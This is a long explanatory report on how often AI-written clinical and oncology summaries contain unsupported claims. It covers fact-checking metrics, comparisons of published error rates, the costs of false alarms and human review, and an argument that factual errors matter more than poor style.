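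The summary of the invented lung cancer case contains ten claims. If the judge checks them against the chart, it finds seven supported claims and three with one wrong attribute each: the EGFR variant, the "biopsy-proven" status of the adrenal metastasis, and the treatment start date.

(7 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.85

A simple count of supported claims gives 0.70. The wrong EGFR variant earns half credit because the tumor does have an EGFR mutation. Correcting either the variant or the start date would raise the score to 0.90. A strict judge might also reject the metastasis altogether, which would lower the score to 0.80.

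Blondeel and colleagues tested the first version on the records of 71 patients. Medically trained annotators accepted 99.9% of the extracted claims as valid. The model's importance grades matched theirs exactly 60% of the time and were within one level 93% of the time. Its entailment decisions, which determine whether a claim is supported, matched theirs in 88% of cases. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.976 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the entailment step was clearly less reliable than the annotators.

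They also measured how closely TBFact F1 followed expert assessments of whole summaries. Three standard correlation coefficients ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yim and colleagues found much weaker relationships in their larger study. The table gives the average of the same three coefficients between scores for the description part of the summaries and oncologists' overall ratings.

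| Score | Molecular board | Regional center | Stanford | Essen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.178 | 0.181 |
| ROUGE | 0.213 | 0.057 | 0.243 | 0.245 |
| LLM judge's overall rating | 0.277 | 0.043 | 0.320 | 0.303 |
| TBFact precision | −0.052 | 0.058 | 0.024 | 0.171 |
| TBFact recall | 0.311 | 0.036 | 0.189 | 0.282 |
| TBFact F1 | 0.343 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.287 |

The LLM judge in this table rated each summary on completeness, accuracy, relevance and overall quality, without splitting it into facts. TBFact F1 did better than the judge on the molecular board's long summaries. At Stanford, where summaries were limited to 999 characters, the judge and even ROUGE did better than TBFact F1.

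These results are weak evidence of which score is best at finding errors. At the regional center, 91% of the ratings were 4 or 5, so there was almost no variation for a score to predict. An oncologist there also gave full marks for accuracy despite the conflict between the left and right upper lobes. A checker that caught this kind of discrepancy would have correlated less with the ratings.

When people grade a summary fact by fact, their scores can track perceived accuracy. On the molecular and Stanford datasets, hand-graded precision had average correlations of 0.517 and 0.797 with the oncologists' accuracy ratings. The LLM judge's own accuracy ratings correlated less strongly with the oncologists' ratings, at 0.237 and 0.399. Yim and colleagues found that automated entailment became much less accurate when events in two texts were hard to match. This can happen when a summary compresses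 a long history or the patient has had many similar events, both common in oncology.

### Checking against the whole chart

TBFact needs a reference summary, which a hospital will not have for most new patients. Yim and colleagues therefore tested a reference-free version, TBFact-RF. It calculates precision in the same way but checks each fact against the patient's whole available history.

On the summaries from Essen, TBFact-RF correlated less with oncologists' overall ratings than TBFact F1 did, with averages of 0.142 and 0.287. On a separate task, predicting the board's recommendations, the correlations were 0.015 and 0.226. TBFact-RF also scored summaries 10 to 20 percentage points higher than TBFact F1. The gap was larger for recommendations, where one Google model scored 0.609 on TBFact-RF and 0.166 on TBFact F1.

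Yim and colleagues explain that a long history contains support for almost anything a model is likely to mention, including details that do not matter to the board. A summary can therefore earn a high score while leaving out the main problem. They conclude that TBFact-RF should not be used alone to measure quality.

The correlation probably dropped mostly because TBFact-RF leaves out recall, not because it checks summaries against the chart instead of the reference. TBFact F1 includes recall, so TBFact precision is a fairer comparison. On the Essen summaries, TBFact precision had a correlation of 0.171, only slightly above TBFact-RF's 0.142. For recommendations, the correlations were 0.023 and 0.015. Ratings of overall quality depend partly on what a summary omits, which neither precision score measures.

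The chart is still the right text to check for unsupported claims against, because a reference summary omits many true details. Yim and colleagues suggest using TBFact-RF as a factuality gate, a first check that a summary must pass before a more expensive LLM judge rates it. They call this low-cost, but they also report that checking against an entire record, sometimes more than ten years long, greatly increased the computing required. Retrieval reduces the computing, but the search may miss the decisive entry.

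### Rare errors and false alarms

A checker's usefulness depends on its sensitivity and specificity, and on how common errors are. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it passes.

Suppose that 3% of claims are wrong, and that the checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93%. These numbers are illustrative. Among 1,000 claims, 30 are wrong and 970 are right. The checker flags 27 of the wrong claims and about 68 of the right ones:

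share of flags that are real errors = 27 ÷ (27 + 68) ≈ 28%

Nearly three out of four flags are false alarms. The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates with the same checker.

| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Wrong claims flagged | Right claims flagged | Flags that are real errors | Wrong claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 69 | 11% | 1 |
| 30 | 27 | 68 | 28% | 3 |
| 100 | 90 | 63 | 59% | 10 |

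As summaries improve, a growing share of the flags will be false, and clinicians may start to dismiss them without looking. Raising the checker's specificity helps most. If the summaries had an error rate of 3%, this checker would need a specificity of about 97% for half its flags to be correct.

Overall agreement doesn't show how well a checker finds unsupported claims. The checker in this example gives the right verdict on 92.9% of claims, close to VeriFact's published figure, but one that approved every claim would be right 97% of the time and catch no unsupported claims. Anyone choosing a checker should therefore ask for its sensitivity and specificity on unsupported claims. Sensitivity is hard to measure because clinicians often disagree about which claims are unsupported, as they did in Chung and colleagues' study.

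Even with many false alarms, the checker could save a lot of time. In the preprint, clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements three times each, or about 2.4 minutes per verdict. At that pace, reviewing all 1,000 claims would take about 41 hours, and reviewing only the 95 flagged ones would take about 4. The real saving would be smaller, because the clinicians judged all of a patient's statements together and did not have to open a new chart for each one. A summary with 20 claims would have about two flags.

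Several judges can reduce false alarms by voting. If three judges with the same sensitivity and specificity made independent mistakes, a majority vote would flag about 29 of the 30 wrong claims and only 14 right ones, so about 68% of the flags would be real. The actual gain will be smaller because language models often misjudge the same ambiguous sentence, and three judges that receive the same incomplete search results will all lack the same evidence.

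*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a jury of this kind to check whether discharge summaries included the key facts clinicians had listed. The jury's chance-corrected agreement with the physicians' majority vote was 0.81, statistically no worse than a single expert's. Because the jury starts from that list, it can find omissions, which VeriFact cannot. A hospital could use both methods, but clinicians would have to write the list for each case.

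### Checking and then revising

Some systems also rewrite the claims that fail. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one that answers medical questions. It drafts an answer from retrieved texts and splits it into facts, then searches again for each fact and marks it true or false. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again, for up to three rounds, then writes a new answer that includes the corrected facts. A medical expert with nine years' experience in radiation oncology wrote the instructions and examples for the models.

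The same loop could revise a patient summary, using the chart as the source. In the invented lung cancer case, a good search would find the genetic report, and the model could then replace "exon 19 deletion" with "exon 20 insertion". Deleting the claim instead would remove the error but leave the board without the biomarker result.

False alarms matter more when the software rewrites the claims it flags. In the example with 1,000 claims, it would rewrite 95, of which 68 were already correct. If it fixed all 27 real errors but introduced an error into one in 20 of those 68, it would add three or four new errors to the three it had missed. The total number of errors would fall from 30 to six or seven. That is a large improvement, but a clinician who trusted the revised text might not look for the new errors.

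Repeated checks also give a wrong claim more chances to pass, and once it passes, the loop no longer checks or revises it. If the reviser fails to fix a wrong claim and each check independently has a 90% chance of catching it, the claim has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three checks.

A safer design shows the clinician the original claim, the proposed correction and the chart entry behind it. In particular, the system should not change doses, dates or gene variants without showing the clinician. The hospital should also check the final text with a different checker or by hand, because a system that rewrites a summary until one checker accepts it will almost always score well on that checker.

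## How often summaries contain unsupported claims

Published error rates for AI-written medical summaries vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a review of 30 studies whose hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the 30 tested their models on data from another institution. Few studies use cancer records, and those that do measure accuracy in different ways.

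### Rates from cancer records

Radiologists need to know a patient's cancer history before they interpret a scan. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* describes a June 2026 study in *Radiology* by Karan Jani and colleagues at the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology in St. Louis. Twenty radiologists chose ten items for a short history, including earlier treatment and the sites of metastasis. Software then retrieved the relevant parts of each record, and one of three OpenAI models filled in the items. The researchers checked the results by hand for 50 patients drawn at random from 2,433 with thoracic cancers.

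Accuracy was 93.3% with GPT-4o mini, 97.3% with o3-mini and 97.9% with GPT-5-mini. If these figures count each of the ten items separately, GPT-5-mini got about one item wrong for every five patients.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers compared the histories with the retrieved text, not the whole chart, so errors caused by a failed search could count as accurate. An editorial published with the study asked for further tests on fragmented records, where failed searches are a particular concern.

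The completeness scores are harder to interpret than the accuracy scores because the researchers based the standard for completeness on GPT-5-mini's own output. GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% for completeness, compared with 62% for GPT-4o mini and 66.7% for o3-mini.

Blondeel and colleagues counted 4,322 claims in the summaries that Microsoft's Patient History agent wrote for 71 patients, or about 61 per summary. The clinicians' summaries had about 22 each, after the researchers removed claims they could not confirm from the available notes. The notes supported 96.3% of the agent's claims, which leaves about 160 unsupported, or just over two per patient. Most of these were valid inferences from several notes, so fewer than 80 were real errors, or at most about one per patient on average.

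The method could also have missed errors, because GPT-4.1 passed a claim if any single note even partly supported it. For example, a claim with the right operation but the wrong date could pass. The 96.3% is therefore biased in both directions, and Blondeel and colleagues' data do not show which bias is larger.

Kiiskinen and colleagues report an almost identical figure for VISTA Architect, but their 96.4% is the share of correct values in 15 preset fields, not the share of supported claims in a free-text summary.

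Two smaller evaluations counted errors by summary or by patient. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, an LLM judge gave 23 of 103 summaries less than full marks for faithfulness, although some of these lost marks only for breaking formatting instructions or omitting required identifiers. In *Large Language Models for Oncologic Note Summarization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues compared how OpenAI's o1 and resident physicians at Stanford summarized the same consultation notes for eight patients with head and neck cancer. Three residents rated the summaries without knowing their source, and none rated their own.

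The average correctness score was 4.33 out of 5 for o1 and 4.28 for the residents. The raters found errors in o1's summaries for two patients and in the residents' summaries for four. With only eight patients, these counts can't establish which made errors less often. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of patients with an error are 3% to 65% for o1 and 16% to 84% for the residents. The task was also easier than preparing a tumor board case, because each summary covered a single note.

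### Ratings that do not give an error rate

Several oncology studies asked clinicians for an overall rating instead of a count of unsupported claims. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* collected 57 survey responses from five Mayo Clinic physicians on breast, liver and bile duct, and brain tumor cases. Average scores were above 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 for every quality rated, including perceived factuality. The same factuality score could reflect several trivial mistakes or a single serious one, so readers can't convert it into a share of wrong claims.

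In *What matters when generative artificial intelligence enters the clinic*, Ehsan, Jang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on radiation oncology tasks. For the two summarization tasks, a score of 5 meant no hallucinations and 4 meant very few. The programs averaged at least 4 for accuracy on these tasks, but the scores don't give the number of hallucinations, and every summary could still have contained a false statement. Each task also used only one patient's document.

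Liu, John and Sarkar compared AI-written summaries of pathology reports with the summaries in physicians' notes for 94 patients who had a first consultation at a thoracic clinic. They tested six open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. Reviewers gave four of the models higher ratings than the physicians for completeness and similar ratings for correctness.

The ASCO Post's *Large Language Models May Generate Concise, Coherent Pathology Summaries, Reducing Physician Burden* reports that the models did better than physicians at producing "accurate and comprehensive" summaries. The reviewers' ratings support only "comprehensive." The models beat the physicians on automatic scores, but those measured similarity to the original reports, which favors summaries that copy more of the text. The statistical test for correctness found no sign of a difference between models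 and physicians (P = 1.000), but both groups' summaries could still have contained errors.

### From claims to summaries

An error rate per claim can sound reassuring when the rate per summary is not. If each claim has the same chance p of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, then for a summary with n claims:

chance of at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Microsoft agent's summaries had about 61 claims each. At an error rate of 1% per claim, about 54% of summaries would have all 61 claims right (0.99⁶¹), and about 46% would contain at least one error. The table shows the results for other error rates and numbers of claims.

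| Unsupported claims | Summary with 10 claims | Summary with 20 claims | Summary with 61 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 46% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 71% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 96% |

A hospital that wanted at most 5% of 61-claim summaries to contain an error would need a per-claim error rate below about 0.084%, or one wrong claim in roughly 1,190. No oncology study described here comes close to showing a rate that low. If the 2.1% error rate of GPT-5-mini in the *Radiology* study applied to each of the 61 claims, about 73% of summaries would contain an error. At the same rate, about 19% of the ten-item histories in that study would contain an error, because they contain fewer statements.

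However, errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, which lowers the share of summaries affected. With a 1% error rate per claim and 61 claims per summary, the average summary contains 0.61 errors. If each affected summary contained three errors, only about 20% of summaries would be affected, compared with 46% if errors occurred independently.

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports both rates for the same 327 nursing records. With accurate transcripts as input, the average hallucination rate was 2.35%, but only 28 records (8.56%) contained any hallucination. The average rate in those 28 was therefore about 27%. The conversion formula would have given a poor estimate here because the detected hallucinations were concentrated in so few records. A study should report both rates, since neither can be calculated exactly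 from the other.

### Two GPT-4 studies with similar results

General medicine has larger studies, two of which used GPT-4 versions from June 2023. These two are too old to predict how current models perform, but they show how much the unit of counting can change the impression a result gives.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors judged that 84 of these could affect diagnosis or treatment.

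Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the notes of 100 emergency department visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary and found hallucinations in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% and omissions in 47%. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors.

Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences, so under the independence formula, a rate of 1.47% per sentence means that about 35% of notes would contain a hallucination. This is similar to the 42% of summaries in Williams and colleagues' emergency study. The number of errors per document is also similar. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinations, or 0.42 per note, but they included contradictions in that count. Williams and colleagues counted contradictions separately as inaccuracies, so the comparable figure for their study is 48 hallucinations plus 10 inaccuracies, or 0.58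 per summary.

Part of the remaining difference arose because software had removed identifying details from the emergency notes. GPT-4 produced 15 of the 48 hallucinations by trying to fill the blanks. In one, the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, although the actual diagnosis was migraine. Live hospital records do not have these blanks. Without the 15 errors, the total falls to 0.43 per summary, almost the same as in the primary care study, although the match is partly coincidence because the two tasks were different.

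Another 27 of the 48 concerned care after the visit, such as a specialist appointment that nobody had arranged, advice on when to return, or an instruction to continue the usual medicines. Such statements appear in most discharge summaries, so a model is likely to add them even when the note doesn't mention them. An invented referral could matter in oncology too, if each team assumed that another had arranged a biopsy or genetic test.

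In the primary care study by Asgari and colleagues, omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations, with 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations per note. The reported percentages make the gap look smaller, with an omission rate of 3.45% that is only a little over twice the hallucination rate. This is because the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, while the hallucination rate is a share of the much smaller number of sentences in the notes.

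### A tool built into the hospital record

One tool already in use had a much higher rate. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who tested Epic's IP Insights across seven hospitals. The tool writes summaries inside the hospital record. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. On average, each summary had about 60 claims, close to the Microsoft agent's 61, and about seven were flagged.

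Some flags may be false alarms, and the detector may have missed some unsupported claims. Bodanki and colleagues developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims, leaving about nine disagreements. If the same pattern held in the other summaries, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were missed errors. Five summaries are too few to rule out values beyond this range, especially if the detector's accuracy varied between patients.

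Yesil Science describes nearly one in eight of the tool's clinical facts as fabricated, which overstates the result because a detector may also flag a wrong date or a debatable inference. It also matters whether the detector compared the claims with the patient's full record or only with the notes the tool drew on, which averaged just 5.8% of those available. Yesil Science does not specify which.

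The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers generated summaries twice, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs matched in meaning. So a clinician who checks one version cannot assume that a colleague who regenerates the summary will see the same claims.

### The rates side by side

The next table converts the counted results to errors per summary. For the *Radiology* study, the conversion assumes that accuracy refers to the ten items. The totals cannot be used to rank the models, because longer summaries have more room for errors and the studies define errors differently.

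| Study | Writer | Text used for checking | Judge | Published result | Errors per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Radiology* study described by AuntMinnie | GPT-5-mini | Retrieved text | Researchers | 97.9% accuracy | 0.2 |
| Blondeel and colleagues | Patient History agent | Each note separately | GPT-4.1 | 96.3% of claims supported | 2.3, mostly valid inferences |
| Wu and colleagues | o1 | One consultation note | Residents | Errors for 2 of 8 patients | 0.4 |
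| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | Consultation transcript | Doctors | 1.47% of sentences | 0.4 |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | One emergency note | Residents | Hallucinations in 42% of summaries | 0.6, with inaccuracies |
| Preprint described by Yesil Science | Epic's IP Insights | Not specified | Automated detector | 11.79% of claims | 7.1 |

### Why the figures differ

The reported rate of unsupported claims depends heavily on what counts as an error. In 2024, the company Mendel tested summaries of patient records by GPT-4o and Llama 3. According to MDedge, almost every summary contained at least one hallucination. Clinical Trials Arena reports that Mendel's definition included content that was "too general" compared with the notes. Under that rule, "chemotherapy" could count as a hallucination when the notes name carboplatin and pemetrexed, even though the statement is true. *Beyond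 Literal Summarization* reports that the rate in Augnito's test fell from 35.2% to 9.1% under a more lenient judge, which also shows that a change in the rules can affect the rate more than most differences between models do.

Even with the same instructions, reviewers count differently. *CARE* had two clinicians and an automated labeler mark hallucinations in the same sentences. In a set of 465 sentences, the clinicians marked 32 (6.9%) and 28 (6.0%), and the labeler marked 22 (4.7%). In another set of 228 sentences, one clinician marked 12 and the other marked 6, and they agreed on only four. A study with one reviewer could have reported either 5.3% or 2.6% for the same text.

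Judging a summary as a whole tends to give a lower error rate than checking each claim. In the study by Zeba and colleagues, two clinicians compared 104 machine-written summaries with hospital records and found 97 (93.27%) accurate, which leaves errors in 6.7%. If each summary had 20 claims with independent errors, the rate per claim would be 0.35%, less than a quarter of the rate per sentence that Asgari and colleagues found. The model may have been that accurate, or the clinicians may have overlooked small errors or not counted them against an otherwise accurate summary.

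The amount of source material also matters. Williams and colleagues used emergency notes with a median length of about 800 words and excluded any of 3,500 tokens or more. Wu and colleagues also used single notes. In both studies, the model and the reviewers could read everything relevant at once. A cancer chart with thousands of entries gives the model more chances to miss a correction and the reviewers more chances to miss an error. Low rates of unsupported claims on single notes are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a summary of several years of treatment will be.

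Newer models usually do better on the same task. Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4, and found hallucinations in 64% of its summaries and inaccuracies in 36%. In the *Radiology* study, the error rate fell from 6.7% with GPT-4o mini to 2.1% with GPT-5-mini. Small models fine-tuned for one task can still do badly. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reported hallucination rates of 23–25% for summaries of stroke procedures.

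Instructions and workflow can matter even more than the model. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. In another experiment, GPT-4 filled in a fixed structure under detailed rules on style and precision, and the 25 notes contained only three hallucinations. The 1.47% average includes setups that no hospital would choose, and a hospital's rate will depend on how its vendor has configured the tool.

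### Clinicians' error rates

Clinicians also make mistakes in summaries, so a machine's error rate should be compared with theirs. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. Their own average of 0.42 hallucinations per note is lower, but the comparison is rough because different reviewers produced the two figures.

Direct comparisons between AI and physicians have mixed results. In the small Stanford study, o1 and the residents received similar scores, and the pathology models matched physicians for correctness. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot with an AI tool in Epic on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written hospital summaries than of those written by physicians, yet the senior physicians who reviewed the notes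 found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The rate of errors that reach the next reader therefore depends on how carefully someone corrects the draft as well as on how often the model is wrong.

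## Why a factual error should count for more than poor style

Because clinicians and models both make mistakes, a hospital will often have to choose between flawed drafts. One may read well but contain a wrong fact, while another is accurate but clumsy. The case for preferring the accurate draft rests on four claims:

1. A wrong fact can change a patient's treatment, whereas awkward prose mostly costs time.
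2. Readers can see awkward prose but often miss a plausible false statement.
3. Clinicians and software copy false statements into later notes.
4. Polish, meaning fluency, organization, concision and professional tone, is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Changed treatment and lost time

In the invented lung cancer case, the model wrote in good clinical English that the tumor had an EGFR exon 19 deletion, when it had an exon 20 insertion. A hurried clinician might have summarized the same chart like this: "Lung adeno RUL, st IV, effusion +ve. EGFR ex20 ins. L adrenal ?met, no bx. Carbo/pem/amivantamab from 9/2/26." An oncologist might need an extra minute to decode this note, but every fact in it is correct, while the model's polished summary could lead the same oncologist to choose the wrong drug.

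The time lost to bad writing is limited, because a reader who gives up on a summary can write a new one, but the harm from a wrong treatment has no such limit. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* estimates that writing a hospital discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes. Editing usually takes less. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

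Bad wording can also mislead readers about the facts. If a patient's treatment began on 9 February 2026 and the summary gives the date as "9/2/26", an American reader would take it to mean September 2. Wording that would lead a competent reader to a false belief should count as a factual error, even if the writer knew the right date.

Most wrong facts, however, would not change treatment. Williams and colleagues graded the potential harm of errors, including omissions, in AI summaries of emergency visits. The errors averaged 0.57 on a scale that goes up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. A tumor board can use a clear summary that gives the wrong year for a childhood tonsillectomy, but it cannot use an accurate one that nobody can follow. Factual errors should therefore outrank poor style only when they could change a decision. Many facts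 in an oncology summary, such as the stage and the gene variant, could change a decision if they were wrong.

Poor organization may do more than waste time. Yim and colleagues surveyed 15 doctors in the United States and Britain about their tumor boards. Nine said a case discussion lasts 10 to 20 minutes, and two said less than 10. On the molecular board, clinicians' reference summaries averaged about 1,500 words across the description, history and supporting data. If a summary that long mentions only once, in the middle, that a patient has reached the lifetime limit for doxorubicin, the board may miss it. Oncologists in the study also wanted shorter treatment histories, although Yim and colleagues did not measure how often readers missed a fact because of its position.

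A buried fact can have the same effect as an omitted one, so a reviewer should count it as an omission. To test for this, the reviewer can give the summary to a clinician who does not know the patient, allow as much reading time as a tumor board member would have, and then ask for the facts the board needs. The test measures whether information reaches the reader, so a summary with an ugly layout can still pass.

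### What reviewers catch

Doctors who edit AI drafts correct some kinds of error far more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 children at one pediatric emergency department. Staff assembled some children's discharge documents from standard templates. For the others, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor then reviewed.

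The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts. The main outcome was how well families' understanding at follow-up matched the record, and it hardly differed between the two groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The researchers also counted the errors that doctors corrected before signing.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Left in the final record |
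|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The doctors corrected 82% of the unsupported additions but only 27% of the wrong expansions. Both rates are uncertain because there were few errors. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 60% to 95% and 11% to 50%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

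A likely reason is that an invented statement stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something the doctor wrote. There are many chances for the same mistake in oncology notes. "PD" usually means progressive disease, but it can also mean Parkinson's disease, and either could appear in an older patient's history.

Yesil points out that counting edits does not measure the errors reviewers missed. The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully. An audit has to compare the drafts and the signed versions with the source notes.

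None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate for such records could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also covered short emergency visits, after which the doctor could check the draft from memory. A clinician who prepares a tumor board case from another hospital's records can't check a draft that way.

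Human review can catch many errors. *For the record* cites evidence that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words often make a sentence look odd, which gives the reviewer a reason to check it, whereas a sentence with the wrong side of the body or the wrong date looks normal. Even specialists looking for planted errors in simulated oncology discharge summaries found fewer than half. Readers are therefore least reliable at catching false statements that are plausible for the patient.

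### Copying into later notes

To spread, an error must pass from the draft into the signed record and then into another note. The evidence for the first step is good. In the pediatric trial, 20 of the 44 errors in the table remained after the doctors' review.

Other hospitals also use much of what the models write. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a Dutch academic hospital. At Stanford, 11 hospital physicians used a tool that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that they used its text in 57% of their final notes across 384 discharges.

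The second step has less support. Park and colleagues' survey of a breast surgery clinic showed that clinicians do copy text between notes, but neither that survey nor these pilots traced a false statement from one note to the next. A later clinician may also correct the mistake. If three more clinicians reused the text and each caught errors at the rates in the pediatric trial, about 38% of the wrong expansions would survive all three, compared with fewer than 1% of the unsupported additions. This calculation assumes that every clinician checks the text afresh. Someone who trusts a signed note will probably check less carefully, so more errors would survive.

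Clinicians copy both clumsy sentences and false statements, but only the false statements do more harm when repeated, because repetition makes them more convincing.

### Polish as a guide to accuracy

If well-written summaries were usually accurate, a busy reader could use the quality of the writing as a rough check on accuracy. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* tested how closely different qualities of summaries go together. Staff at Careology, which makes an app for monitoring cancer patients, wrote the paper. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to summarize the symptoms, medications, weight, vital signs, mood and diary entries that patients had recorded in the app. A Mistral model then scored 103 summaries.

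Readability correlated at no more than 0.22 with any other measure, so it could explain at most about 5% of the variation in faithfulness or completeness. Length was also a poor guide to accuracy. Longer summaries scored higher for helpfulness (correlations of 0.41 to 0.49) but not for faithfulness (−0.08 to −0.13). The faithfulness correlations are too close to zero to show that longer summaries were less faithful, and FactScore, a separate accuracy measure, rose slightly with length.

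Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from these numbers. At least half of the summaries had the same readability score, 0.75 out of 1, and most had full marks for faithfulness. When scores vary this little, correlations tend to be low whatever the real relationship. The judge was also erratic. It lowered one summary's faithfulness score for a wrong date, but its explanation shows only that the summary left the year out of "Nov 21st". And data that patients enter in an app are much simpler than a cancer chart.

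The judge scored 94 summaries for professional style, and the average was 0.979. At least three quarters had full marks and none scored below 0.75, while faithfulness ranged from 0 to 1 across the whole set. If nearly every summary sounds professional, a professional tone cannot help a reader pick out the inaccurate ones.

Tone may still influence how useful a summary seems. The judge's helpfulness scores correlated more strongly with professional style (0.47) than with FactScore (0.42) or faithfulness (0.34). These differences are small, but they are a reason not to treat a helpfulness score as a measure of accuracy.

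Nineteen staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London separately rated summaries from 1 to 5 after reviewing the patients' data. Some of their lowest ratings, 2.5 to 3, went to summaries with outdated information. The Careology team suggests that these summaries were "well-structured but incorrect". The team later found that they had not made clear which period they covered.

A comparison of models also shows that better grammar doesn't guarantee better coverage. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) had six small open models summarize 30 patient records for radiologists about to interpret an abdominal CT. Experts scored all 180 summaries. One of Google's Gemma models beat a larger Qwen model on grammar and terminology but did significantly worse on relevance and completeness. Both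 had similarly low rates of hallucination, so the comparison doesn't show that a model with better grammar can be less truthful.

A human reader can also find a text clearer without being able to confirm that it is accurate. Hagland (2026), in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, reports that nurses who reviewed 117 postoperative summaries found AI could make surgeons' notes clearer, but they still had questions about accuracy and timeliness.

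When a total score combines polish and content, strength in one can hide weakness in the other. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a study at a Dutch hospital in which clinicians scored each summary for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The AI summaries were less complete but more concise, and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both groups. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones. They rejected nine of the 292 AI summaries outright.

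*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) made a similar comparison for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, overall quality did not differ significantly, although the AI summaries were more concise and coherent and the physicians' were more comprehensive. A hospital that looked only at overall quality would miss that the AI summaries left more out.

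### Omissions and false additions

The most serious objection concerns omissions. Blondeel and colleagues used recall as the main score for their tumor board software because they consider omissions riskier in oncology than "extraneous details". But extraneous details may be true, so this does not compare omissions with false statements. They also warn that even minor hallucinations can compromise patient safety.

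Still, omissions are a good reason for concern. Asgari and colleagues found that they were about nine times as common as hallucinations in the primary care notes they studied, so the average hallucination would have to be about nine times as harmful as the average omission for the total harm to be equal. According to epocrates, missing details were the main concern in the Stanford pilot. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports the same worry among senior doctors in Britain, where a London hospital trust is piloting AI discharge summaries.

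Omissions can also be harder to catch than false statements. *For the record* explains that a reviewer has no wrong text to correct and has to notice that something is missing.

An omission is more dangerous, partly, when the reader doesn't notice it. An oncologist expects to see an EGFR result for a patient with metastatic lung adenocarcinoma, so a missing result prompts them to look for it. A wrong result is worse than a missing one because it removes that prompt. But few readers would notice if a summary left out chest radiation from ten years ago. They would probably assume the patient had never had it, just as if the summary had said so.

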